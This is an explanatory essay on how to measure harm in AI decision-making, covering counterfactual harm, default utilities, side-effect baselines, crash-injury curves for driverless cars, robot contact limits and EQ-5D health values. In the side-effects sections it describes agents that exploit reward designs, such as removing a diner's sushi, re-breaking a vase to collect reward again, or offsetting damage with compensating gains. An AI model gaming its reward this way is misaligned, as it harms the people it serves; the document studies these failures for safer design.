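A second example from Richens and colleagues shows how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Alice has invested $80, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

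An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. The standard remedy in finance is to subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the return. The assistant then enlarges the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large, but no size of penalty makes it take the free $10. The variance includes market swings that the assistant did not cause and can reduce only by shrinking or cancelling the investment. Cancelling costs Alice money whenever the investment would have returned more than $80, which is about 58% of the time.

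Adding $10 harms nobody, so a harm-averse assistant has no reason to avoid the trade. Multiplying the investment by 20 makes every loss 20 times as large, so the expected harm is about $158. The assistant prefers to add $10 if λ is above about 11.9. With λ = 10, it still multiplies the investment even though Alice has a one-in-six chance of a loss, so a harm-averse agent isn't necessarily cautious.

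Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to data from randomised trials. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They calculated that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have responded to a different dose, which no trial can observe directly.

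### A default level of utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default utility, d, in place of a default action. Roughly, d is the level of utility that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions: the outcome's utility is below d, and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. In their later work on quantity, Beckers and colleagues define the amount of harm as

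max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) is the utility of the better outcome. If several alternatives would have been better, the harm is the largest of these values.

The paper illustrates the definition with a restaurant bill of $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and a 20% tip is customary, so the default utility is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip. If she gives all of it, she does the waiter no harm, because she could not have done better. If she gives $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, even though $30 would be best for the waiter. Minimising harm is therefore a weaker requirement than maximising the other person's utility.

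The choice of default can change which option does less harm. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery either cures the patient (utility 1) or kills them (utility 0). If the default is full health and the risk of death is small, medication does more harm than surgery, because it leaves the patient short of full health. If the default is 0.5, because the patient has been taking the medication for some time and has grown used to it, medication does no harm, and surgery with a 10% risk of death has an expected harm of 0.05.

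### From 0% and 10% to 16% and 20%

For the same two treatments, Beckers and colleagues get a harm of 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. Part of the difference comes from the meaning of "cause". Under the everyday "but-for" test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. Halpern's definition of actual causation allows the same comparison to be made while holding some other facts fixed as they really were.

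Suppose a patient dies of an allergic reaction to Treatment 2, but the disease would have killed them anyway. By the but-for test, the treatment did not cause the death. Halpern's test holds fixed the fact that the disease did not kill this patient. Given that fact, the patient would have lived without the treatment, so the treatment caused the death. By this test, Treatment 2 causes the death of every patient who dies after receiving it, which is 20% of those treated.

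Treatment 1 also leaves 20% of patients dead, but the treatment itself never kills anyone. Of those who die, 80% are not allergic to Treatment 2 and would have survived with it, so choosing Treatment 1 instead caused their deaths. They make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all patients. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, no matter which facts are held fixed. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default, so the percentage of patients whose deaths are caused by the choice of treatment is also the expected harm of that choice.

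The calculation can be split into steps by first widening the set of alternatives and then changing the test for causation.

| Alternatives considered | Test | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment only (Richens and colleagues) | But-for | 0% | 10% |
| Every other option | But-for | 16% | 16% |
| Every other option (Beckers and colleagues) | Halpern's | 16% | 20% |

When all the options are considered and the but-for test is used, the treatments tie. The four-point gap in the last row comes entirely from patients whom Treatment 2 kills but whom nothing would have saved. Richens and colleagues give a different reason for preferring Treatment 1, which is that Treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

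Beckers and colleagues have three objections to the rival method: it uses but-for causation, it compares each treatment only with no treatment, and it takes the outcome without treatment as the default. With that default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They argue that leaving patients untreated would then be preferable to giving Treatment 2, which contradicts medical practice.

That conclusion follows if the doctor minimises harm alone, but Richens and colleagues maximise U − λh. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so doing nothing scores higher only if λ is above 3. The objection still matters in practice, because the λ of 100 from the dosing example would rule out Treatment 2 even if it were the only treatment available. The designer can also change the default, for example to Treatment 1 if guidelines require it. Withholding Treatment 1 then harms the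 30% of patients it would have saved.

In reply to the suggestion that every option should be considered, Richens and colleagues say that medicine usually measures harm against a placebo. If a patient dies after Treatment 1 but would have lived with Treatment 2, they would call Treatment 1 less beneficial for that patient, not harmful.

They defend but-for causation with a case in which Halpern's test seems to go wrong. An officer leaves a soldier to drown in a river. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he does not, so the soldier dies either way. But Halpern's test allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. The rescue would then have succeeded, so the test counts the officer as having harmed the soldier. The test can also require a search through a very large number of combinations of facts. Beckers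 and colleagues expect most practical cases to have too few variables for this to matter, but even a single variable, such as a drug dose, can take any value in a range.

Beckers and colleagues offer their own counterexample. A doctor follows the guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default for this question is giving no treatment. Philosophers can choose a suitable default after hearing the story, but the designer of a reward function must choose one in advance, including for cases the designer has not thought of.

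### Acting first, and failing to help

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so by the but-for test Alice did him no harm. Philosophers call this problem preemption. An agent trained on a but-for score could take food, tools or computing time from someone without penalty whenever a third party was about to do the same.

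Alice harmed Bob by Halpern's test, which allows holding fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing. Richens and colleagues get the same answer with a "path-specific" version of their formula, which ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this version comes with no principled way to choose which effects to ignore, so a modeller could choose them to get the desired result.

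Richens and colleagues argue that the question is ambiguous, using two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. In both stories, Bob is worse off than if neither Alice nor Eve had acted, but better off than if Eve had acted and Alice had not. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. To match these intuitions, Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the theft but include it in the shooting.

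Beckers and colleagues instead distinguish harm from strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. In their example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and its driver is injured, but less severely than he would have been otherwise. The car harmed him, but not strictly. If it could also have alerted him in time to avoid both collisions, it harmed him strictly, so the verdict depends on which options the model includes. The thief and the shooter get the same verdict under this distinction, so only a different default utility could give them different verdicts.

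The default also has to distinguish doing harm from failing to help. If Alice thinks about giving Bob some golf clubs and decides against it, he is worse off than he would have been, but few people would say that she harmed him. If she is a shop assistant and withholds clubs he has already paid for, she does harm him. Richens and colleagues set the default action to "no clubs" in the first case and "clubs" in the second. Beckers and colleagues change the default utility in the same way, and note that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

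The food-sharing model has the same ambiguity. When the Possessor eats while the Partner is hungry, the meal does no harm if the default is to eat, but it does about 2.9 units of harm, measured in drive, if the default is to feed a hungry Partner. Nothing in the simulation can settle which default is right, because that depends on what the Possessor owes the Partner.

The philosopher Ben Bradley regards preemption and failure to benefit as very serious problems for the counterfactual account. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), he concluded that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble", as Beckers and colleagues quote him, and should be replaced by better-behaved notions. A designer can partly follow this advice by specifying the comparison instead of relying on the word "harm". "Loss of utility relative to a placebo" is a precise quantity whether or not it matches what people ordinarily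 mean by harm. But the designer must still decide which comparison to use in the reward function. Maximising welfare without any comparison would leave the two treatments tied.

### What outcome data can show

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Expected harm depends on how each patient's outcome with the treatment compares with that patient's outcome without it, but a trial shows only how often each outcome occurs in the treated and untreated groups.

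Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients recover without Treatment 2 and 80% recover with it. The other 20% are allergic to the treatment and die from it. If the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would recover untreated, half of these deaths, or 10% of all patients, are people who would otherwise have lived. That figure is 20% if all the allergic patients would have recovered untreated, and zero if none would have. The trial results would be the same in all three cases.

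Richens and colleagues used this gap to prove that, under fairly weak conditions, for any reward that depends only on contexts, actions and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which maximising the reward causes needless harm, even if the agent retrains. The proof constructs environments with the same outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. The reward ranks the actions identically in all of them, so its ranking must be wrong in at least one. A designer could add an extra penalty for deaths after Treatment 2, for example, but the right penalty would change if the allergy became more common among robust patients. The theorem does not show that an agent is likely to encounter such an environment.

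Outcome data can still set limits on the harm. For a treatment that patients either survive or don't,

max{0, P(recover untreated) − P(recover treated)} ≤ harm ≤ min{P(recover untreated), P(die treated)}

The range is 0 to 0.2 for Treatment 2, and the same for Treatment 1, which has the same recovery rate. We can tell that Treatment 1 is harmless because we know it does nothing to the patients it fails to cure. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in place of h when the causal model is unknown. This guarantees at least the intended harm aversion, but here it would give both treatments a harm of 0.2 and leave them tied again.

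*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) confirms that even randomised trials generally cannot identify the rate of harm, and studies how to narrow the range by dividing patients into groups. Suppose a blood test splits the patients in half. In one half, 90% recover untreated and 65% recover with treatment, so treatment harms between 25% and 35%. In the other half, 10% recover untreated and 95% recover with treatment, so it harms between 0% and 5%. The overall recovery rates are still 50% and 80%, but the range for the harm rate in the whole population is now 12.5% to 20%. The paper also proves that two groups, if chosen well, are enough to reach either the best possible lower limit or the best possible upper limit.

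With trial data alone, a lower limit above zero means that treatment reduces the recovery rate in some group, which doctors could see by comparing recovery rates. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) calls such a reduction interventionist harm and distinguishes it from counterfactual harm, in which treatment kills some people who would have lived without it, even if it saves more. To detect counterfactual harm, Mueller and Pearl also use data on people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment, which can raise the lower limit.

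The same limitation applies to inferring how much harm an AI system expects to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) showed in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer can use the system's decisions and their results to narrow the range of possible answers, but generally not to a single one.

### Baselines for agents that act over time

Each example so far has involved a single decision. An agent that acts many times could compare the present state with the initial state, or with what would have happened if it had done nothing, either since the start or only at the latest step. Researchers have studied these baselines mainly in work on side effects, which are unwanted changes an agent makes while doing its task.

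One approach rewards the agent for being able to return to the initial state. This fails when the task requires an irreversible change. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette can never restore the initial state, so it loses the same reward whether it breaks one egg or sets the kitchen on fire.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues instead gave an agent extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A task that would take n steps from the present state adds γⁿ to this reward, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses the reward for that task. But the agent also has a reason to stop people from using things up. For example, if someone is about to eat a dish of sushi, the agent can keep every future task that involves the sushi achievable by taking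 it away.

To remove this incentive, they added an inaction baseline. Let n′ be the number of steps the task would have taken if the agent had done nothing since the start. The contribution becomes γ raised to the larger of n and n′. If inaction would have made the task impossible, the agent gains nothing by keeping it possible. The agent gets no extra credit for making a task easier than it would have been, but it loses reward for making the task harder.

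The researchers tested these rewards in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a diner. In the others, the agent could reach the goal fastest by breaking a vase or pushing boxes into places where it could not recover them. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking the vase | Trapping the single box | Trapping boxes, out of two |
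|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated the future-task reward exactly, which is feasible only in very small worlds. When a neural network estimated the reward instead, the inaction baseline still reduced interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, but the agent trapped an average of 0.53 out of two boxes.

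Under an inaction baseline, a robot that watches a patient choke does no harm, because the patient would have choked anyway. It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. A parked car can stay where it is, but a car on a motorway will crash if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline policy to future work.

Chance events also make the comparison difficult. Suppose that a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. If the visitor is going to knock it over, the agent should leave the visitor alone; otherwise, the agent should avoid breaking the vase itself. Comparing the outcome with an average over both possibilities would make these cases harder to tell apart. The comparison should instead hold the visitor's behaviour fixed and change only the agent's, just as Richens and colleagues hold a patient's background factors fixed. Krakovna and colleagues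 say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

The baseline can also restart at every step, so the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a problem with this baseline using an agent that has to open a door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Even if the agent predicts this and takes a penalty for opening the door, it has no reason to close the door afterwards, because a broken vase is now the default outcome. A baseline that runs from the start does give it a reason, because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had never acted.

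Richens and colleagues' version of the harm penalty for reinforcement learning has a similar problem. At each step, it compares the immediate reward with the reward the default action would have brought from the same state. If a drug damages a patient's kidneys a month later, the default action at that point also starts from a patient with damaged kidneys. The ordinary reward still reflects the damage when it appears, but the harm penalty may not.

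### Making up for damage

In these experiments, the future tasks were the agent's own. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues applied a baseline to the prospects of others. Let V(s) be the total reward that another agent can expect in future from state s. When the learning agent finishes in state s′, its own reward includes a multiple of

Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the initial state and P(V) is the probability or share given to each possible V. If the agent leaves someone worse off than at the start, its reward falls. If it leaves them better off, it gains no more than if it had left them as they were.

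Suppose two colleagues in a workshop each start with an expected future reward of 10, and the agent leaves one with 6 and the other with 15. The average rises from 10 to 10.5, so without the minimum the agent would gain. With the minimum, the second colleague counts as 10, so the benefit to them no longer makes up for the damage to the first. The average is then 8, and the agent loses.

The minimum does not prevent offsetting within a single V. If the agent breaks a colleague's saw, which lowers V by 4, and fetches them timber that raises V by 4, V is still 10 and the agent receives no penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy may still cause damage and do just enough good to balance it. They also allow a single V to combine the prospects of several people, so a benefit to one person can again offset a loss to another.

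Offsetting can be good, as when an agent closes a door it opened and so keeps a vase from breaking. But Krakovna and colleagues also describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. With an inaction baseline that runs from the start, the agent has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A baseline that restarts at every step prevents this, but it also removes the reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the baseline that runs from the start and rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact, instead of for moving it.

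That remedy protects what the task was meant to achieve, but it would not stop the agent from offsetting a broken saw with timber. A designer could prevent this by applying the minimum separately to each kind of loss, such as injuries, tools and working time, so that a gain of one kind could not cancel a loss of another. The agent would then need a separate measurement for each kind.

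## Turning physical measurements into a harm score

Physical injury is one of the few losses for which a designer can take a complete welfare map from published work. Crash researchers have spent decades studying how collision speed affects injury. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that uses this kind of knowledge to choose a driverless car's path. In its map, the loss is injury and the baseline is the same person without the collision.

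*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes the procedure in more detail. Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of possible paths for the next two seconds. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by a harm score, H, between 0 and 1, to get the risk to that person. It then combines everyone's risks, using several rules for sharing them fairly, and weighs the result against progress and comfort.

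### The change in velocity

The main state variables are the masses and velocities of the two parties and the angle α between their directions of travel. The map first reduces these to Δv, the change in a party's velocity during the collision. For road user A in a collision with B,

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

The square root is the two parties' relative speed. The fraction follows from conservation of momentum if they move off together after the impact (a perfectly inelastic collision). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the same simplifying assumption.

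Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, so their relative speed is 10 m/s. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s, and the car's by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s.

The planner's formula accounts for a crash being much worse for one side than for the other. If a 1,500 kg car and a 15,000 kg truck meet head-on at 10 m/s each, the car's velocity changes by 18.2 m/s and the truck's by only 1.8 m/s. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the planner for overlooking this difference. It also makes the sounder criticism that the planner estimates the probability of a collision only from its own predictions, although a driver with the automated car in their blind spot may be much less certain of what is about to happen.

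Δv is a crude summary of a collision, since it doesn't include what a pedestrian's head strikes or how they land on the road. But *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) cites research in which two more elaborate measures predicted injury no better than Δv. A planner can also calculate Δv before a collision, as it must for a very large number of possible collisions.

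### From velocity to injury

The second part of the map is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

With a larger c₀, harm begins at higher speeds. c₁ sets how steeply harm rises with speed, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the curve to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database of crashes reported to the police. They fitted one version for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians, cyclists and others without protection.

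H is the probability that a person's worst injury is grade 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). A broken thighbone usually counts as a 3. This threshold is written MAIS3+, where MAIS stands for Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale. A score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of an injury at least that serious, rather than an injury one-fifth as bad as the worst possible.

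The paper does not give the fitted coefficients, so this example uses illustrative values of 4 for a pedestrian's c₀, 6 for the car occupants' c₀, and 0.2 per m/s for c₁ in both cases. It omits the adjustment for impact area. In the collision above, the pedestrian's harm score is 0.11 and the occupants' is 0.003. If the car were travelling at 5 m/s, the pedestrian's score would be 0.045. A planner that minimized only the pedestrian's risk would therefore choose a 2% chance of hitting them at 5 m/s (a risk of 0.0009) over a 1% chance at 10 m/s (0.0011).

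A curve fitted to crash records also reflects peculiarities of the records. Geisslinger found that crashes into the driver's side came out as worse than identical crashes into the passenger side, because every moving car in the data had a driver while the passenger seat was often empty. He removed the difference by making the two sides symmetrical.

Unreported crashes are harder to correct for. Suppose 10 of every 100 collisions at a certain speed cause serious injury, and the police record all 10 but only 40 of the other 90. The records then show a 20% risk of serious injury instead of 10%. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2017), a study of French crashes, weighted its data to allow for mild injuries that the police had missed.

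### The score as a training cost

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used the same harm formula to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning. The agent's ordinary reward already included a penalty of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, regardless of speed. The new cost used both H and the probability of each collision, so it increased with impact speed and let the agent learn from dangerous situations that did not end in a crash.

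Li and Okhrin tested the agent on 75 recorded traffic scenes not used in its training. The average risk to others was 0.40 without the new cost and 0.07 with it, under the strictest of three limits on the total. An agent trained to limit only the risk to its own car also reduced the risk to others, to 0.10, so most of the improvement came from generally safer driving. These risks are measured with the score itself, so they are not evidence that the score tracks real injuries.

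Geisslinger and colleagues compared the original planner with one that protected only its own car across 2,000 simulated scenes. The highest predicted risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the original planner, but the total harm to them from simulated accidents was similar with both. The researchers attribute this discrepancy partly to inaccuracies in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents.

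### What the score leaves out

Geisslinger and colleagues exclude property damage from their harm score because they give clear priority to personal injury. They also exclude age, gender and quality of life because ethics committees and the law in many countries rule out such distinctions.

The case for leaving age out of the harm score is strong if a car would use age to decide whose life is worth more, and weaker if it would use age to predict injury. Older people are more easily hurt, so a higher score would make the car more careful around them. But when the car can't avoid endangering one of two people, the same adjustment would shift the danger to the younger one. The car would also have to guess people's ages from camera images.

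The score leaves out lesser injuries because it only counts those above the threshold. A collision with a 90% chance of breaking somebody's wrist and a 5% chance of injuring them seriously scores 0.05. A collision that usually causes no injury but has a 6% chance of causing a serious one scores 0.06, so a planner that minimizes the score would choose the first collision.

Geisslinger and colleagues also decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. In practice, their score treats the two as equal, and it counts a broken thighbone the same as permanent paralysis or death. They defend this on the grounds that the probability of a MAIS3+ injury should rise and fall with the severity of the crash. This is reasonable when two collisions differ mainly in speed, because a faster impact also makes death more likely, but it is less reasonable when one collision would break a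 leg and the other would crush a chest.

With death as the threshold, the numbers are much smaller. *Influence of impact speed estimation errors* gives a logistic curve for pedestrian deaths, based on 490 accidents in Germany between 1999 and 2007:

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090·v))

where v is the impact speed in km/h. At 36 km/h, the probability is 2.5%, so the collision that scored 0.11 with the illustrative coefficients for serious injury would score 0.025.

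A designer can also combine several thresholds. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) plots separate curves for MAIS1+ through MAIS5+ and for death. Subtracting the probability of MAIS3+ from that of MAIS2+ gives the probability that the worst injury is exactly grade 2. The designer could then multiply each grade's probability by a value for how bad that grade is and add the results. This would count the broken wrist, but it requires the explicit judgement about death and disability that Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to avoid. The curves also have to be consistent. For rear-end collisions, the paper's MAIS1+ curve is too low at velocity changes above 85 km/h to fit with the curves for worse injuries, so the subtraction could give a negative probability.

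*EPSM* (2025), a method for testing how well driverless cars perceive their surroundings, sorts outcomes into three bands. If a pedestrian or cyclist has at least a 50% chance of dying, the score is between 0.8 and 1. Otherwise, if the chance of death or serious injury is at least 50%, the score is between 0.4 and 0.8. Anything less scores below 0.4. A likely death therefore always ranks above a likely injury, but a 49% chance of death or serious injury falls into the same band as minor damage to bodywork.

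### Older pedestrians and taller vehicles

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) identifies three main influences on a pedestrian's injuries: the pedestrian's age, the size and type of the vehicle, and the impact speed. It holds the first two fixed to simplify both the modelling and the ethics. If a harm score can include only one of the three, speed is a sensible choice. According to *Improving Pedestrian Safety*, by the German car industry association VDA, impact speed is the best predictor of how badly a car will injure a pedestrian in a frontal collision. But the research that VDA describes still produced separate injury curves for adults and older people.

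The error from using a single curve depends on the speed. Suppose, for illustration, that an older pedestrian's odds of dying (the probability of death divided by the probability of survival) are three times the average at any given speed. The German curve then gives these probabilities of death:

| Impact speed | Average pedestrian | Pedestrian with three times the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 2.5% | 7.2% |
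| 50 km/h | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| 70 km/h | 35.4% | 62.2% |

On this curve, tripling the odds has the same effect as adding 12 km/h to the impact speed. A car that used the average curve would therefore underestimate the danger to this person as much as if it had underestimated every impact speed by 12 km/h.

The planner's formula includes the vehicle's mass, but mass has little effect on the result for a pedestrian. Replacing the 1,500 kg car with a 3,000 kg pickup raises the pedestrian's Δv only from 9.5 to 9.8 m/s, and the illustrative score from 0.110 to 0.114. The formula omits the height of the vehicle's front end. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2025) analysed 202 pedestrian crashes to estimate how speed and front-end height together affect injury. They argue that a risk curve is valuable only if its data represent the vehicles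 now on the road. By that standard, a curve from German crashes before 2008 is a poor guide to American streets with many tall pickups.

Vehicle shape is easier to account for than age, because a manufacturer knows the shape of its own vehicle and can use a suitable curve without classifying pedestrians.

### Contact limits for robots

Standards for robots that work beside people use limits instead of a continuous score. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits how hard a robot may press on or strike each region of the body, based on pain thresholds. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates requirements from that specification, according to The Robot Report.

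According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the limits in the new standard distinguish between a robot that clamps part of the body, so that the person can't move away, and one that only pushes it. They cover both pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters more for broad or padded surfaces. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project listing from the German standards body, shows that work on the underlying data continues, with another standard on biomechanical thresholds, ISO 15066-1, in preparation since June 2025.

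A limit maps physical measurements to only two welfare values, acceptable and unacceptable. If the limit for a hand is 140 newtons, a push of 139 is acceptable and a push of 141 is not. Working faster or being gentler with somebody else doesn't make the harder push acceptable. The designer also doesn't have to decide how much pain is worth a minute of production. Because the limits are based on pain, they cover the care robot that grips an arm too hard without injuring it, which a score based on serious injury would miss.

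A harm score that penalizes only contact above a force limit gives a robot no incentive to be gentler below it. If the limit is 140 newtons, the robot could push a worker's hand with 139 newtons a hundred times a day without penalty. A designer could address this by keeping the limit and adding a small penalty below it that increases with force. Limits intended for factory workers may also be too high for a frail patient.

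Strict limits work best for machines that can safely stop. A moving car sometimes has no acceptable path. Geisslinger's planner has a maximum acceptable risk, but if every path exceeds it, the planner chooses among them based on risk alone, without counting progress or comfort. In his 2,000 simulated scenes, the total harm from accidents was 15.2 without a limit and 12.0 with a limit of 10⁻⁵, but it rose to 12.7 with a stricter limit of 10⁻⁶. Geisslinger attributes this rise to the other simulated vehicles not reacting to the car, which meant that slowing down or stopping could cause accidents.

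### Slow collisions

The shape of a continuous curve matters most at its two ends. A logistic curve never reaches zero, and Geisslinger acknowledges that his gives some harm even when Δv is zero. He considers this unimportant for cars, because a collision always involves some change in velocity. But the curve also overstates the harm of very slow contacts. The German curve gives an impact at 0 km/h a 0.1% chance of killing a pedestrian, so 25 harmless touches score as much as one impact at 36 km/h. If a delivery robot brushes against people in a crowd all day, these touches could make up most of its total harm score.

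Other designers have deliberately raised the low end of the severity scale. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a system that checks the paths proposed by a driverless car's planning software. Its original injury curves ran from 0 to 1, and the designers added 1 at every speed so that even the slowest collision would carry a penalty. The worst collision therefore counts only twice as much as the mildest, so a planner that simply added up these severities would choose one almost certainly fatal collision over three light bumps.

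A power curve has the opposite effect. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* gives the risk of fatal injury to people in the front seats of a car as (Δv/71)⁴, with Δv in miles per hour. Reducing Δv from 10 to 5 m/s cuts this risk by 94%, from about 1% to 0.06%. On the German curve for pedestrians, the same reduction in impact speed cuts the risk by 80%.

These differences matter because slow collisions are common. Pickering and Burnham cite a British study of 108 collisions with pedestrians in which 85% happened below 50 km/h. A third of the severe injuries occurred below 30 km/h, where a curve for deaths is close to zero.

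### Who gets help under each curve

The shape of the curve also determines whom an agent helps. Let d be a person's deficit, such as a shortage of food, from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Ann's deficit is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.9. A robot can reduce one person's deficit by 0.1, and it chooses the action that lowers the total harm score most. Three possible curves for the harm score H are H = d, H = d² and the logistic curve H = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.5))).

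| Curve | Reduction from helping Ann | Reduction from helping Ben | Who gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.10 | Either |
| Squared | 0.05 | 0.17 | Ben |
| Logistic | 0.07 | 0.03 | Ann |

Every row uses the same measurements, weights and available help. The squared curve gets steeper as the deficit grows, as in the drive function, where a meal is worth more to a hungrier animal. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at Ben's level, so a small improvement for him hardly changes the score.

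The same flatness means that harming Ben further adds little to the logistic score. If the robot has to add 0.1 to somebody's deficit, that score rises by 0.15 if it chooses Ann but by only 0.01 if it chooses Ben, so it would choose Ben. Under the squared curve, the increases are 0.07 for Ann and 0.19 for Ben, so it would choose Ann.

The amount of help available can reverse the logistic result. A robot that plans how to use all five units of help does best by giving them all to Ben, which lowers his deficit to 0.4 and the total score by 0.71. Removing Ann's deficit completely takes three units and lowers the score by only 0.11. But a robot that looks only one step ahead starts with Ann, because the first unit given to Ben lowers the score so little.

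A logistic curve sometimes favours the person in greater danger. The German curve, like the squared curve, gets steeper as speed rises, but only up to about 77 km/h. Reducing an impact from 60 to 50 km/h lowers the probability of death by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for reducing one from 36 to 26 km/h. At city speeds, a planner using this curve would therefore prioritise the person facing the faster impact.

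At higher speeds, the curve flattens because a probability can't exceed 1. Once a MAIS3+ injury is almost certain, a faster impact barely changes the score, though it can still turn a survivable injury into a fatal one. With a separate term for death, braking would still lower the score noticeably at these speeds.

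## Why the same readings can mean different welfare

A crash curve that leaves out age gives a frail pedestrian and a robust one the same score for the same impact, however accurately speed is measured. Self-reported measurements have the same problem. A well-documented example is EQ-5D, a health questionnaire whose scores help decide which treatments the National Health Service in England pays for.

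### A welfare map in national use

EQ-5D covers five dimensions of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work and housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, EQ-5D-5L, respondents choose one of five levels for each, from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems, or unable to do it). This gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles, which researchers write as five digits. Somebody with no problems has the profile 11111, and the worst profile is 55555.

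A table called a value set turns each profile into a number. A value of 1 means full health and 0 is equivalent to death, according to *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), an announcement from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Each problem subtracts an amount that depends on its dimension and level. Economists multiply this number by time in years to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so two years at 0.5 count as one QALY. The same profile always gets the same number, whoever reports it.

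The amounts come from interviews with members of the public, most often using a method called time trade-off. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used it to value life with a rare skin disease. The interviewer describes a state of health and asks the participant to choose between ten years in that state and a shorter life of t years in full health. Both options end in death. The interviewer varies t until the participant has no preference, and the state's value is then t/10. Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years in the state gives it a value of 0.7.

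For states that seem worse than death, the standard interview adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. A participant who finds six healthy years as good as all twenty years values the state at (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4.

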